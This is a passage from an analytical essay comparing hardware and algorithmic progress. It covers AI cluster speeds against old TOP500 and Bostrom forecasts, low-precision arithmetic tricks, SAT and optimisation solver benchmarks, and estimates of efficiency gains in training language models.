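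This comparison shows only that companies have built sites that can do more 16-bit operations per second than the old trend would give at 64 bits. Prometheus might not beat the trend on Linpack, and the site might not even be able to work on a single problem as one machine.

Prometheus's Linpack score would also depend heavily on the type of chip. Microsoft's Eagle, an H100 machine on the TOP500, scores about one-fiftieth of its 8-bit peak on Linpack. At that ratio, Prometheus would score about 30 exaflops, 14 times LineShine's score but only a seventh to a quarter of what the old trend would give. Newer chips can have less 64-bit speed relative to their 8-bit speed. If a site matched Prometheus's 8-bit speed with NVIDIA's Rubin chips, its 64-bit peak would be only 2.8 exaflops, about the same as LineShine's.

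Whether to measure a cluster's speed in 16-bit or 64-bit operations depends on the purpose. A 16-bit number holds about three significant decimal digits, and a 64-bit number holds about sixteen. Counting 16-bit operations is useful for training neural networks, but in a long physical simulation, the rounding errors of 16-bit arithmetic can build up over many steps until the result is worthless.

The old forecasts also differ in the numerical precision they call for. The TOP500's editors predicted Linpack scores, so only 64-bit operations count toward their forecast. Bostrom estimated the computing power of a brain and assumed that each of its signals carries about 5 bits, so requiring 64-bit arithmetic seems unnecessary for his. His faster curve, which doubles every 12 months, gives about 540 exaflops for May 2026, and Prometheus exceeds that at 16-bit precision.

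### Getting 64-bit answers from low-precision hardware

Software can refine a low-precision result into a high-precision one. The HPL-MxP benchmark does this with a method called iterative refinement. Suppose we want to solve 3x = 1 but have only a rough value for one-third, 0.33. Multiplying 3 by 0.33 gives 0.99, which is 0.01 too low. Multiplying that error by 0.33 gives a correction of 0.0033, and adding it improves the answer to 0.3333. Another round gives 0.333333.

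HPL-MxP has a computer solve a large system of equations. The computer eliminates the unknowns at low precision, which takes by far the most computation, then measures the remaining error at high precision and corrects the answer. Each correction takes little computation because the amount of arithmetic grows with the square of the number of unknowns, while for elimination it grows with the cube. The method works only if the first answer is close enough for the corrections to converge.

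The gain varies greatly between machines. TOP500 reports that Aurora's HPL-MxP score is 11.5 times its Linpack score. The ratio is 24.4 for SoftBank's CHIE-4 and only 3.6 for LineShine. Even El Capitan's leading score of 16.7 exaflops is between a thirteenth and a seventh of the level implied by the old trend.

A machine can also have two scores. Lockwood reports that AIST, a Japanese institute, ran the benchmark on its ABCI 3.0 computer at both 16 and 8 bits, and the machine held sixth and tenth place at the same time.

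The Ozaki scheme goes further and reproduces 64-bit multiplication itself. It splits each long number into short pieces, multiplies the pieces on low-precision circuits and adds up the results. In decimal terms, suppose a circuit can multiply only two-digit numbers and we want 1234 × 5678. We can split the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, and make four small multiplications:

12 × 56 = 672
12 × 78 = 936
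34 × 56 = 1,904
34 × 78 = 2,652

Shifting each result to its proper place and adding gives 6,720,000 + 93,600 + 190,400 + 2,652 = 7,006,652, the exact answer.

A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 significant bits, which fit into eight seven-bit pieces. Multiplying every piece of one number by every piece of another takes 64 small multiplications, or 36 if the program skips products too small to affect the result. This saves time only if the low-precision circuits are fast enough to make up for the extra work. On Rubin, the 8-bit peak is about 530 times the 64-bit peak, so the method could save time even if each 64-bit operation took more than a hundred 8-bit ones.

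Lockwood writes that the scheme can give an equally accurate answer much faster than 64-bit circuits, but that the TOP500's rules don't allow it in Linpack. The rule makes sense for comparing circuits, because the scoring formula would credit a machine using the scheme with 64-bit operations that its circuits never performed. But a scientist who needs an accurate answer would still get it sooner from that machine.

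A better program can therefore raise the apparent speed of the hardware. The TOP500's founders are handing control of the list to a group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and Lockwood hopes this will lead to a more modern way of ranking machines. If the new organisers allowed the Ozaki scheme, scores could jump between two editions without any new chips. Chip designers could also rely on the scheme and leave out most of their 64-bit circuits. Linpack scores under the present rules would then fall, even if scientific programs ran faster.

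### Faster hardware or larger budgets

Figures from Pilz and colleagues suggest that, at least since 2019, AI clusters have been above the old trend more because companies spent more than because hardware improved faster than forecasters expected. Measured in doublings, about two-thirds of the growth in the speed of leading clusters came from greater spending on hardware and one-third from more speed per dollar.

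Comparing company clusters with public ones, which belong to governments and universities, strengthens the case. Pilz and colleagues also measured each cluster at whichever of 32, 16 or 8 bits was fastest. On that measure, speed per dollar grew at almost the same rate in both groups, by a factor of 1.47 a year for companies and 1.51 for public owners. Spending on hardware grew much faster for companies, by a factor of 2.05 a year, compared with 1.38 for public owners. The uncertainty ranges are wide, but the difference in spending holds despite them.

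Over a longer period, better hardware accounts for more of the growth. ASCI White scored 4.9 teraflops on Linpack in November 2000, and Colossus had a 16-bit peak of 198 exaflops in March 2025, about 25 doublings higher. Colossus cost about 45 times as much after inflation, which accounts for between five and six of those doublings. If its ratio of Linpack score to 16-bit peak were the same as Eagle's, Colossus would have scored about 8 exaflops on Linpack, so the switch from measured 64-bit speed to peak 16-bit speed accounts for another four to five. The remaining 15 doublings are growth in 64-bit speed per dollar, one every 19 months. If the cost estimate for Colossus is wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time could be as short as 17 months or as long as 22.

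On this calculation, hardware roughly kept pace with Bostrom's slower curve, and higher spending and lower precision accounted for the rest of the growth. Lower precision is partly a real hardware advance, because engineers designed circuits for the short numbers that neural networks can use. But it is hard to repeat indefinitely, because going from 64 bits to 16 took two halvings, and two more would leave only 4 bits.

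Forecasts of the fastest machine's speed arguably never assumed a fixed budget. The old TOP500 trend depended on builders buying more chips, so it seems unfair to disqualify AI companies for doing the same when judging forecasts that predicted only a record speed. Bostrom, however, recommended forecasting with price-performance, which measures computing power per dollar.

The source of the growth matters for predicting the next few years. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if their trends continue, the leading cluster in 2030 will cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts. They think companies could probably find the money and the chips, but that power will be the main constraint. The largest site Epoch AI expects, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2.3 gigawatts in 2028, in line with the 2 gigawatts that Pilz and colleagues extrapolate for that year. Companies could also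 reduce the power needed at each site by spreading a training run over several.

If budgets stopped growing and speed per dollar kept improving at the rate Pilz and colleagues found, the speed of leading clusters would double every 27 months. The TOP500 record has doubled every 24 to 27 months since its growth slowed in 2013.

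## Old and new solvers run on old and new computers

The TOP500's rules isolate hardware by making every computer use the same method. To isolate software, researchers can do the reverse and run an old and a new program on one computer. If they repeat the test on an old computer, they can measure both kinds of progress and see how they combine. Suppose the four runs take these (invented) times:

| | 2000 computer | 2020 computer |
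|---|---|---|
| 2000 program | 1,000 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 2020 program | 100 seconds | 5 seconds |

Each row compares the two computers running the same program and shows a 20-fold gain from hardware. Each column compares the two programs on the same computer and shows a 10-fold gain from software. The hardware gain is the same in both rows and the software gain is the same in both columns, so they multiply to a 200-fold gain.

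With real programs, the hardware gain may depend on which program is run. If the new program took 2 seconds on the new computer instead of 5, the hardware gain would be 20 for the old program and 50 for the new one. This could happen if the new program used processor features that the old computer lacks. There would then be no single figure for either hardware or software progress.

### Twenty years of SAT solvers

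In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested all four combinations of old and new solvers with old and new computers. The solvers were programs for the Boolean satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT problem is a list of conditions on statements that can each be true or false, such as "A or B", "not A, or C" and "not B, or not C". The solver has to find a combination of true and false values that meets every condition or prove that none exists. Here, making A and C true and B false works. Three statements allow only eight combinations, but each extra statement doubles the number, so a hundred statements allow about 10^30.

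SAT solvers avoid trying them all. The dominant method in the early 1990s made one choice at a time, worked out what followed from it and backed up when it reached a contradiction. In the late 1990s programmers added clause learning. After a contradiction, the program works out which choices caused it and adds a condition forbidding that combination, so it doesn't try the same combination elsewhere in the search.

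The researchers used three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. Their old computer had a 467-megahertz Pentium III processor from 1999, and their new one, bought in 2019, had a Xeon processor that they ran at 3 gigahertz. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many each one solved.

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
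| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Average of old solvers** | 53 | 80 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **Average of new solvers** | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, compared with 80 for old solvers on the new computer. Both combinations solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one solver in the group solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have been at least as important as hardware for SAT, though they write that there is no clear winner.

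I would not try to turn this into a percentage.

The average rose from 53 problems to 191, a gain of 138. If the software is upgraded first, it adds 41 problems and the hardware then adds 97, so software accounts for 30 percent of the gain. If the hardware is upgraded first, it adds only 27 and the software then adds 111, so software accounts for 80 percent. The split depends on the order because the new solvers gain far more from a new computer than the old ones do.

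Counting solved problems also doesn't show how much faster solving became. A faster solver adds only the problems that were just out of reach, and their number depends on the test set. Fichte and colleagues rejected a collection from 1992–93 because Glucose solved almost all of its problems in under a second each, and avoided recent competition problems that were too large for the old computer. They chose a set drawn from competitions in 2009 and 2012. Developers had often used that set to tune their solvers, which probably favours the new ones.

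Other choices put the new computer at a disadvantage. The researchers limited every run to 512 megabytes of memory, although the machine had 128 gigabytes, and they left out solvers that use several processors at once. The new solvers were also at a disadvantage on the old computer. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved fewer problems there than siege solved on the new machine, possibly because its developers had tuned it for modern processors.

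The result also depends on which old solvers survive and which ones count as typical. The source code of siege seems to be lost, and BerkMin, a successful solver of the same period, would not run on a modern operating system. Satz, from 1998, ran but solved only 9 problems even on the 2019 computer. If the old group had consisted of solvers like Satz, the gain from software would clearly have exceeded the gain from hardware. But the solvers in the old group already had clause learning, the biggest advance of the period, so the experiment mostly leaves out its effect.

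Some solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth give an idea of how much clause learning helps. Knuth wrote them in a uniform style, without special tricks for particular hardware. On the 2019 computer, his basic solver without clause learning solved 4 problems, and his solver with clause learning solved 98.

### Linear and mixed-integer programming

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) measured running times instead of counting solved problems. It tested solvers, which are programs that find the best plan under a set of constraints. In a linear program, every cost and constraint is a weighted sum. A standard example is finding the cheapest diet that provides enough of each nutrient. *Mathematics of Infrastructure Planning (ADM III)* (Borndörfer and Grötschel, 2012) reports that solving a version with 77 foods and 9 requirements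 took 120 person-days on desk calculators in 1947.

In a mixed-integer program, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline schedules. A solver usually begins by ignoring this requirement. If the answer is 3.5 planes, the solver splits the problem into one case with at most 3 planes and another with at least 4, then solves each. Those cases may need splitting again, so the number of cases can become enormous.

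Koch and colleagues compared commercial solvers from 2000–2003 with ones from 2017–2020 on the same modern desktop computer. For each problem, they compared the fastest old solver's time with the fastest new solver's. They measured hardware separately by running a solver from 2000 on that computer and on an 870-megahertz Pentium III. The table also gives the doubling times that their averages imply over twenty years.

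| | Average gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20 times | 4.6 years |
| Software for linear problems | 9 times | 6.3 years |
| Software for mixed-integer problems | 50 times | 3.5 years |

Multiplying the hardware and software gains gives a total gain of about 180 for linear problems and 1,000 for mixed-integer ones. Koch and colleagues had to multiply because the new solvers would not run on the old 32-bit computer, so one of the four combinations of solver and computer went untested. The totals are right only if new solvers gain as much from new hardware as old ones do, and in the SAT experiment new solvers gained much more.

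Software contributed more than hardware to the speedup on mixed-integer problems, partly because these solvers could use so little of the progress in hardware. The TOP500 record rose about 90,000-fold between November 2000 and November 2020. Most of that came from using more processors, more cores and accelerators, while an old solver typically runs on one core. Even the factor of 20 gained from hardware halved when other programs kept the rest of the chip busy. As of 2020, none of the leading solvers used graphics processors, which are poorly suited to problems where most of the numbers are zero. Solvers have since begun to use them, and *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* covers them among the newer techniques.

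The averages also make hardware and software progress look easier to separate than they are. Koch and colleagues let the new solvers use up to eight cores. Programmers had to redesign the algorithms to use several cores, so the benefit can reasonably be called software progress, but there would be no benefit on a chip with one core.

Speed-ups vary widely between problems, which the averages don't show. These four mixed-integer examples compare an old solver on the Pentium III with a new one on the modern computer, so the speed-ups include both hardware and software progress.

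| Problem | Old solver and computer | New solver and computer | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| nw04 | 54 seconds | 1.62 seconds | 33 |
| air05 | 440 seconds | 2.11 seconds | 209 |
| bell5 | 411 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 13,700 |
| neos1171737 | 116,745 seconds | 2.67 seconds | 43,725 |

If hardware accounts for a factor of 20 on each problem, the software gain ranges from less than 2 to more than 2,000. On the last problem, the old solver examined 28,354 cases, while the new one examined only one.

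### Problems the old programs could not solve

An average speed-up depends on which problems go into it. Suppose we test an old and a new program on four problems, using the same computer:

| Problem | Old program | New program | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 2 |
| B | 200 seconds | 10 seconds | 20 |
| C | 10,000 seconds | 50 seconds | 200 |
| D | unfinished after 24 hours | 100 seconds | unknown |

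Researchers usually average speed-ups with a geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios and takes a root, so that one huge ratio doesn't dominate the result. For A, B and C it is the cube root of 2 × 20 × 200, which is 20. The average rises to 63 if we drop A as too easy, and falls to 6.3 if we drop C because it takes too long.

Problem D has no exact ratio because the old program didn't finish within the 24-hour limit. The speed-up is at least 864, since 24 hours is 86,400 seconds, but nobody knows how much longer the old program would have needed. The average speed-up for the same programs on all four problems therefore depends on the time limit and how we count failures. The average is 51 if we treat the old program as finishing at the 24-hour limit, and 91 if we count the failure as ten times the limit. With a one-hour limit and no penalty, both C and D count as 3,600 seconds and the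 average is 18.

Koch and colleagues found the same effect in their own data. On a benchmark of 240 mixed-integer problems, the average speed-up was 37 with a one-hour time limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. It rose to 8,125 when they counted each failure as a hundred times the 24-hour limit. They warn that with a free choice of problems and time limits, "any speed-up factor can be attained".

They therefore calculated their factor of 50 only from problems that both old and new solvers could solve within a day, which were 105 of the 339 mixed-integer problems in their full test set. They reported the failures separately. The old solvers all failed on the same 149 of the 240 benchmark problems, even with 24 hours on the modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those problems and solved 123 of them in under ten minutes.

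Koch and colleagues consider this ability to solve new problems the most impressive progress, and say that their averages considerably underestimate what algorithms have contributed. That seems right for mixed-integer problems, although some biases inflate the averages. Companies had tuned their new solvers on these benchmarks, and the researchers excluded problems that no new solver could finish within six hours.

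Faster hardware would have helped with few of the unsolved problems. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, so a computer 12 times faster would have brought just those 14 under two hours. For the other failures, a forecaster has no figure for how much extra hardware the software progress was equivalent to, because there may be no realistic computer on which the old program would have finished.

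Sometimes, though, the obstacle is hardware. In 2008 researchers published a linear problem called zib03, which had about 29 million variables and needed at least 256 gigabytes of memory with the methods of the time. Nobody could solve it until the following year, when one solver got around the shortage of memory and finished in 139 days. Koch and colleagues describe that first year's progress as "infinite". A later test took 16.5 hours, which was about 200 times faster.

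The measured speed-up of a solver can depend heavily on how failures are treated. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) reports a 29,530-fold improvement in the solver CPLEX between its 1991 and 2007 versions. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the same versions and found an average speed-up of 67.9. Both tests used a library of 1,852 problems and a time limit of 30,000 seconds, but Lodi's average covers only 1,734 of the problems.

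The figures probably differ because Bixby multiplied the gains between successive versions, while Lodi compared the first and last directly. The 1991 version solved only 15 percent of the problems within the time limit, so a direct comparison hides most of its slowness. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) also points out this bias. Multiplying successive gains reduces it, but each gain may then reflect a different set of solvable problems. Neither figure is the true speed-up for a typical problem, and it isn't clear that such a figure exists.

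### The 43,000-fold claim

The best-known number for software progress comes from a single problem. In 2010 a council of scientists advising the American president published *Designing a Digital Future*, a report on computing research. A short section headed "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law" described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in this 43-million-fold improvement, and algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

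The council attributed the example to the German mathematician Martin Grötschel. He seems to have got it from Robert Bixby, a founder of the companies behind the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, because Grötschel acknowledged in his 2012 lecture slides that he had used Bixby's information and some of Bixby's slides. According to Bixby's own slides, he ran old and new versions of CPLEX on the same 2-gigahertz Pentium 4, using a model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables.

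| Version of CPLEX | Running time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | 1 |
| 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

The old version started in Houston on 13 November 2002. The slides give its running time on later dates as Bixby travelled to Berlin, Dagstuhl and Amsterdam. It was still running after 23 days, when he was back in Houston.

The 43,000-fold gain is therefore a measurement on fixed hardware. The 82-year figure is probably a calculation, because 29.8 days multiplied by the hardware factor of 1,000 is 81.6 years. Nobody could have run the program on a 1988 computer for that long, even if the model had fitted in its memory.

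In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) thinks the problem was "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups". She also cites a broader figure from Bixby, a 3,300-fold algorithmic gain for a class of linear problems up to 2004, which is a thirteenth of the gain on the single problem. Bixby had a commercial interest in showing progress, but that is no reason to doubt the running times.

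An answer on the question-and-answer page *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware* points out that the council introduced the case as "just one example". That qualification was easy to lose in retelling. insideHPC's *When Better Code Beats Moore's Law* (2011) relayed a New York Times account that called the problem a "benchmark production-planning task" and gave the same factors as evidence that better algorithms often far outpace faster processors.

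The council conceded in the same section of its report that progress in speech recognition, translation and chess was difficult to quantify (quoted in StorageMojo's *Will algorithms leap Moore's wall*, 2011). Bostrom had written something similar ten years earlier. The council could give a precise number for linear programming because a solver either finds the best plan or doesn't, and anyone with the old software can time it again.

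Bixby estimated in 2002 that algorithms for linear programming had become about a thousand times faster since 1987. Even for linear programming, that rate would have been a bad basis for a forecast. Extending it for another twenty years gives a factor of about 19,000, but Koch and colleagues measured an average of nine. Bixby's slides also report little progress in algorithms for linear problems after 2004, but progress continued for mixed-integer problems. Bixby estimated that today's software on a 1991 computer would beat 1991 software on today's computer by a factor of about 400.

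### Surveys of many algorithms

Grace looked for a more general answer in six areas: SAT solvers, games, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, operations research (which includes mixed-integer programming) and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware.

Few of Grace's sources had rerun old programs on new computers, so she often had to estimate the total improvement and subtract what hardware had probably contributed. Chess programs, for example, had gained around 50 Elo points a year for four decades (Elo rates players by their results against each other). She attributed about half of this gain to hardware, but called the estimates very noisy. One earlier analysis implied that hardware explained all the progress between 1978 and 1989, which she found implausible because newer programs clearly beat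 older ones on equal hardware.

The unit of measurement also affects whether progress seems to speed up or slow down. Each doubling of a chess program's speed doubles the number of positions it examines but adds roughly the same number of points to its Elo rating. Both measures are correct, so a forecaster has to decide which one matters before extending its trend.

Grace gave more weight to competitions than to examples people had picked afterwards, and her SAT data support this choice. Solvers in competitions improved by 5 to 15 percent a year, but in a collection a researcher chose to illustrate progress, the time for one problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001. The same researcher listed another problem that remained unsolved in every test up to 2008.

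Her finding for machine learning is out of date. She reported steeply diminishing gains in accuracy, but AI Impacts later added a warning that the field had progressed much faster since 2013.

The similarity between hardware and software gains might not be a coincidence. *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, suggests that researchers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but need faster computers to explore them. If so, some software progress is a delayed effect of hardware progress. Running old and new programs on the same computer can't reveal this, because the test measures only how fast the programs run, not whether inventing them required faster computers.

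Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, objected that the presidential council had generalised from one example. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each a set of different methods for the same problem. They compared how the number of steps grows with input size n in the worst case, rather than timing programs.

The gain from a better algorithm can depend on the size of the problem. To sort a list of n items, a simple method takes about n² steps and a better one takes about n × log₂(n). For a thousand items, the simple method takes a million steps and the better one about 10,000, so the simple method takes about 100 times as many steps. That ratio rises to about 50,000 for a million items and about 33 million for a billion. Researchers find that improvements in training neural networks also depend on scale.

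Sherry and Thompson calculated annual rates for 110 of the families at three input sizes and compared them with the growth in processor speed.

| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18 percent | 6 percent |
| 1 million | 30 percent | 15 percent |
| 1 billion | 43 percent | 28 percent |

Just under half the families showed little or no improvement even for large inputs. Another 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year, typically because the old method's steps grew exponentially and someone found a method whose steps grew much more slowly. The median family is therefore a poor guide to any particular problem. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarizes the wider literature as showing that algorithmic progress often amounts to doubling the available computing every one to two years.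 Koch and colleagues found slower progress on both of their averages.

Sherry and Thompson found that algorithms improve in large, infrequent jumps, while Grace found fairly smooth progress. The two findings are compatible because Sherry and Thompson counted only changes in how the number of steps grows with the problem size n, while Grace mostly looked at complete programs, whose developers make many small changes. Averaging over many test problems smooths Grace's curve further.

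That measure can miss useful progress. Koch and colleagues found a ninefold gain for linear problems despite very limited theoretical advances, because programmers had prepared the problems better and handled the arithmetic more efficiently. The measure can also count advances that nobody can use, such as methods for multiplying matrices that need fewer steps only when the inputs are impractically large. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed fuller step counts for 65 percent of the families and found that such cases were exceptions.

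Their method does show where this kind of progress must stop. For some problems, mathematicians can prove that no algorithm's step count could grow more slowly with n than that of the best known algorithm. Thompson reported in the keynote talk *Algorithm Improvement* (2022) that nearly two-thirds of the problems had reached that limit.

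## Estimates of efficiency gains in training neural networks

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Unlike a solver's run, training has no definite end point, because performance usually keeps improving slowly with more computation. Researchers therefore choose a level of performance and count the operations needed to reach it.

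These estimates count total floating-point operations (FLOP), not operations per second. At its peak 32-bit speed, an RTX 5090 graphics card would perform 10^16 FLOP in about a minute and a half and 10^22 FLOP in about three years.

The formula for effective compute is then:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training computation

Suppose a laboratory trains one network with 10^22 FLOP in 2020 and another with 5 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024. Suppose also that its 2024 methods could match the 2020 network with an eighth of the computation. The 2024 network's effective compute is then 8 × 5 × 10^23 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 400 times that of the 2020 network. More computation accounts for a factor of 50 and better software for a factor of 8.

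Someone using the 2020 methods would therefore need 4 × 10^24 FLOP to match the 2024 network, though normally nobody tries to. The laboratory measured the factor of 8 at the performance of the 2020 network, and the formula assumes that the factor is still 8 at the higher performance of the 2024 network.

### Retraining networks and fitting published results

The direct way to measure the gain is to train newer designs until they match an older network's score, then compare the number of operations each needed. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown did this with AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest. They found that by 2019 newer designs could match its accuracy with one forty-fourth of the computation, which they reported as a doubling of efficiency every 16 months.

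Retraining is practical when the old system is small and its details are public. Large language models are expensive to train, and companies often keep the details secret, so researchers collect published results and fit a statistical model to them. In its simplest form:

performance = b + k × log(computation)

Here k measures how much performance improves with more computation, and b is the quality of the software, which rises over time. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

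In a 2022 study of image recognition based on published results, Erdil and Besiroglu found that the required computation halved every 9 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months, as reported by Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. For language models, the 2024 study *Algorithmic progress in language models* used 231 systems from 2012 to 2023 and found a halving every 8.4 months, with an interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The central estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over ten years.

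The interval may still be too narrow. The 2024 model assumes that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that laboratories with more computing power may also have better methods, in which case the fit does not separate the two effects. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, accepts the point in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. He calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and writes that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

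Instead of using the formula, other researchers choose a narrow band of scores, find the models that reached it with less and less computation, and fit a line through them. Each band usually contains only a few models, so the line can be implausibly steep. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training computation. A line through those two models would imply a fivefold gain in a month, or 5^12 (about 240 million) in a year. Aaron Scher used this method in 2025 and reported a median gain of 16-fold per year. His best guess was 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

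### Replacing new components with old ones

If efficiency really rose 22,000-fold in a decade, it should be possible to identify the inventions responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do this by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

The researchers worked with language models, networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The error in these predictions is called the loss. The researchers began with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer is a network design from 2017 that processes all the tokens of a passage together, and most current language models use some version of it. In experiments called ablations, the researchers replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more computation the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

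| Component | Older version | Newer version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function that each unit applies to its input | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17 times |
| Encoding of word order | sinusoidal | rotary | 1.44 times |
| Rescaling of numbers inside the network | after each step | before each step | 1.87 times |
| Schedule for the size of adjustments | inverse square root | cosine | under 1.05 times |
| Rule for adjusting the parameters | SGD | AdamW | 1.67 times |

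These gains are small, and they don't multiply. The researchers built a "retro" Transformer with the older versions of the first four components. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern network should be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient when measured. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably run worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so this swap exaggerates how much the modern engine contributes.

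The figure of 1.33 is uncertain. It comes from curves fitted to many training runs, but comparing individual runs gives 2.7. Both figures are below the predicted 3.55.

The researchers also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. At a loss of 5.3, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other papers for three improvements they had not tested:

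- a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token
- a factor of 3 for better training text
- a factor of 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens

The product is 76, which is 290 times too small to explain the earlier estimate.

### Gains that grow with computation

The missing factor could come from scale dependence, because language models in 2023 used millions of times more computation than these experiments. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each amount of computation C:

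retro Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The Transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as computation grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more computation the LSTM needs to match the Transformer. When the Transformer uses 10^16 FLOP, the LSTM needs about 14 times as much. This ratio roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's computation and reaches about 1,400 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's 2023 budget. The paper gives 1,309, presumably from unrounded figures.

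The curves assume that developers divide their computation well between a larger network and more training text, which they did not always do. An influential rule from 2020, by Kaplan and colleagues, put most of any extra computation into the size of the network. Another rule from 2022, called Chinchilla after the model that DeepMind trained with it, puts much more into text. For 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the formulas in the paper by Gundlach and colleagues give the following proportions:

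| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, 2020 | 50 billion | 43 billion |
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 6 billion | 370 billion |

Chinchilla's proportions of model size to training data need 3.7 times less computation than the earlier Kaplan rule to reach the same loss. This gain also depends on scale, since the two rules perform almost equally well at about 10^20 FLOP. It is an unusual innovation because a developer can adopt it by changing only two numbers, the parameter count and the number of training tokens.

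The latest version of the paper divides the gain up to 2023 as follows. The last column gives each change's share of the total number of doublings.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, with Kaplan's proportions | 352 times | 72 percent |
| Kaplan's proportions to Chinchilla's | 3.7 times | 16 percent |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 times | 12 percent |
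| Total | 3,360 times | |

The total gain is equivalent to about 2.1 times a year. This total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate, but the two scale-dependent changes alone account for more than 10 of the 14.4 doublings in that estimate. The table leaves out better text and better tokens. Including them, using the factors of 3 and 1.6 from the small-scale comparison, would bring the total to about 16,000-fold.

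This agreement is not confirmation, because the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP and the comparison extends their curve across more than five orders of magnitude. When the researchers changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, keeping the curves in place at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930. The fitted curves imply that an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match a 2023 Transformer. Nobody has trained one at anything like that scale, so the baseline is calculated rather than measured, like the 82-year running time in the production-planning example.

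LSTMs might also do better than the curve shows. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and found that a two-layer LSTM did worse than their one-layer version, but they acknowledge that a more thorough search could narrow the gap.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the gap already widens within the range of the experiments. The advantage of mixture-of-experts networks may also depend on scale, although Gundlach and colleagues treat it as independent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article, cites two studies in which this advantage keeps growing with computation. One estimates a 7-fold advantage at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold advantage at only 10^20 FLOP.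 Replacing Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 2 with 7 would raise their total to about 12,000.

For small networks trained with 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain from software of only about 20-fold over the decade. They put the hardware gain at 32-fold over ten years, which is Moore's law with a doubling time of two years. Software therefore progressed more slowly than hardware at that scale, although the earlier estimate had put it hundreds of times ahead. The hardware figure is uncertain, however. Speed per dollar would rise 14-fold in ten years at the 30 percent a year that Rahman found for AI chips, and 54-fold at Epoch AI's newer rate of 49 percent.

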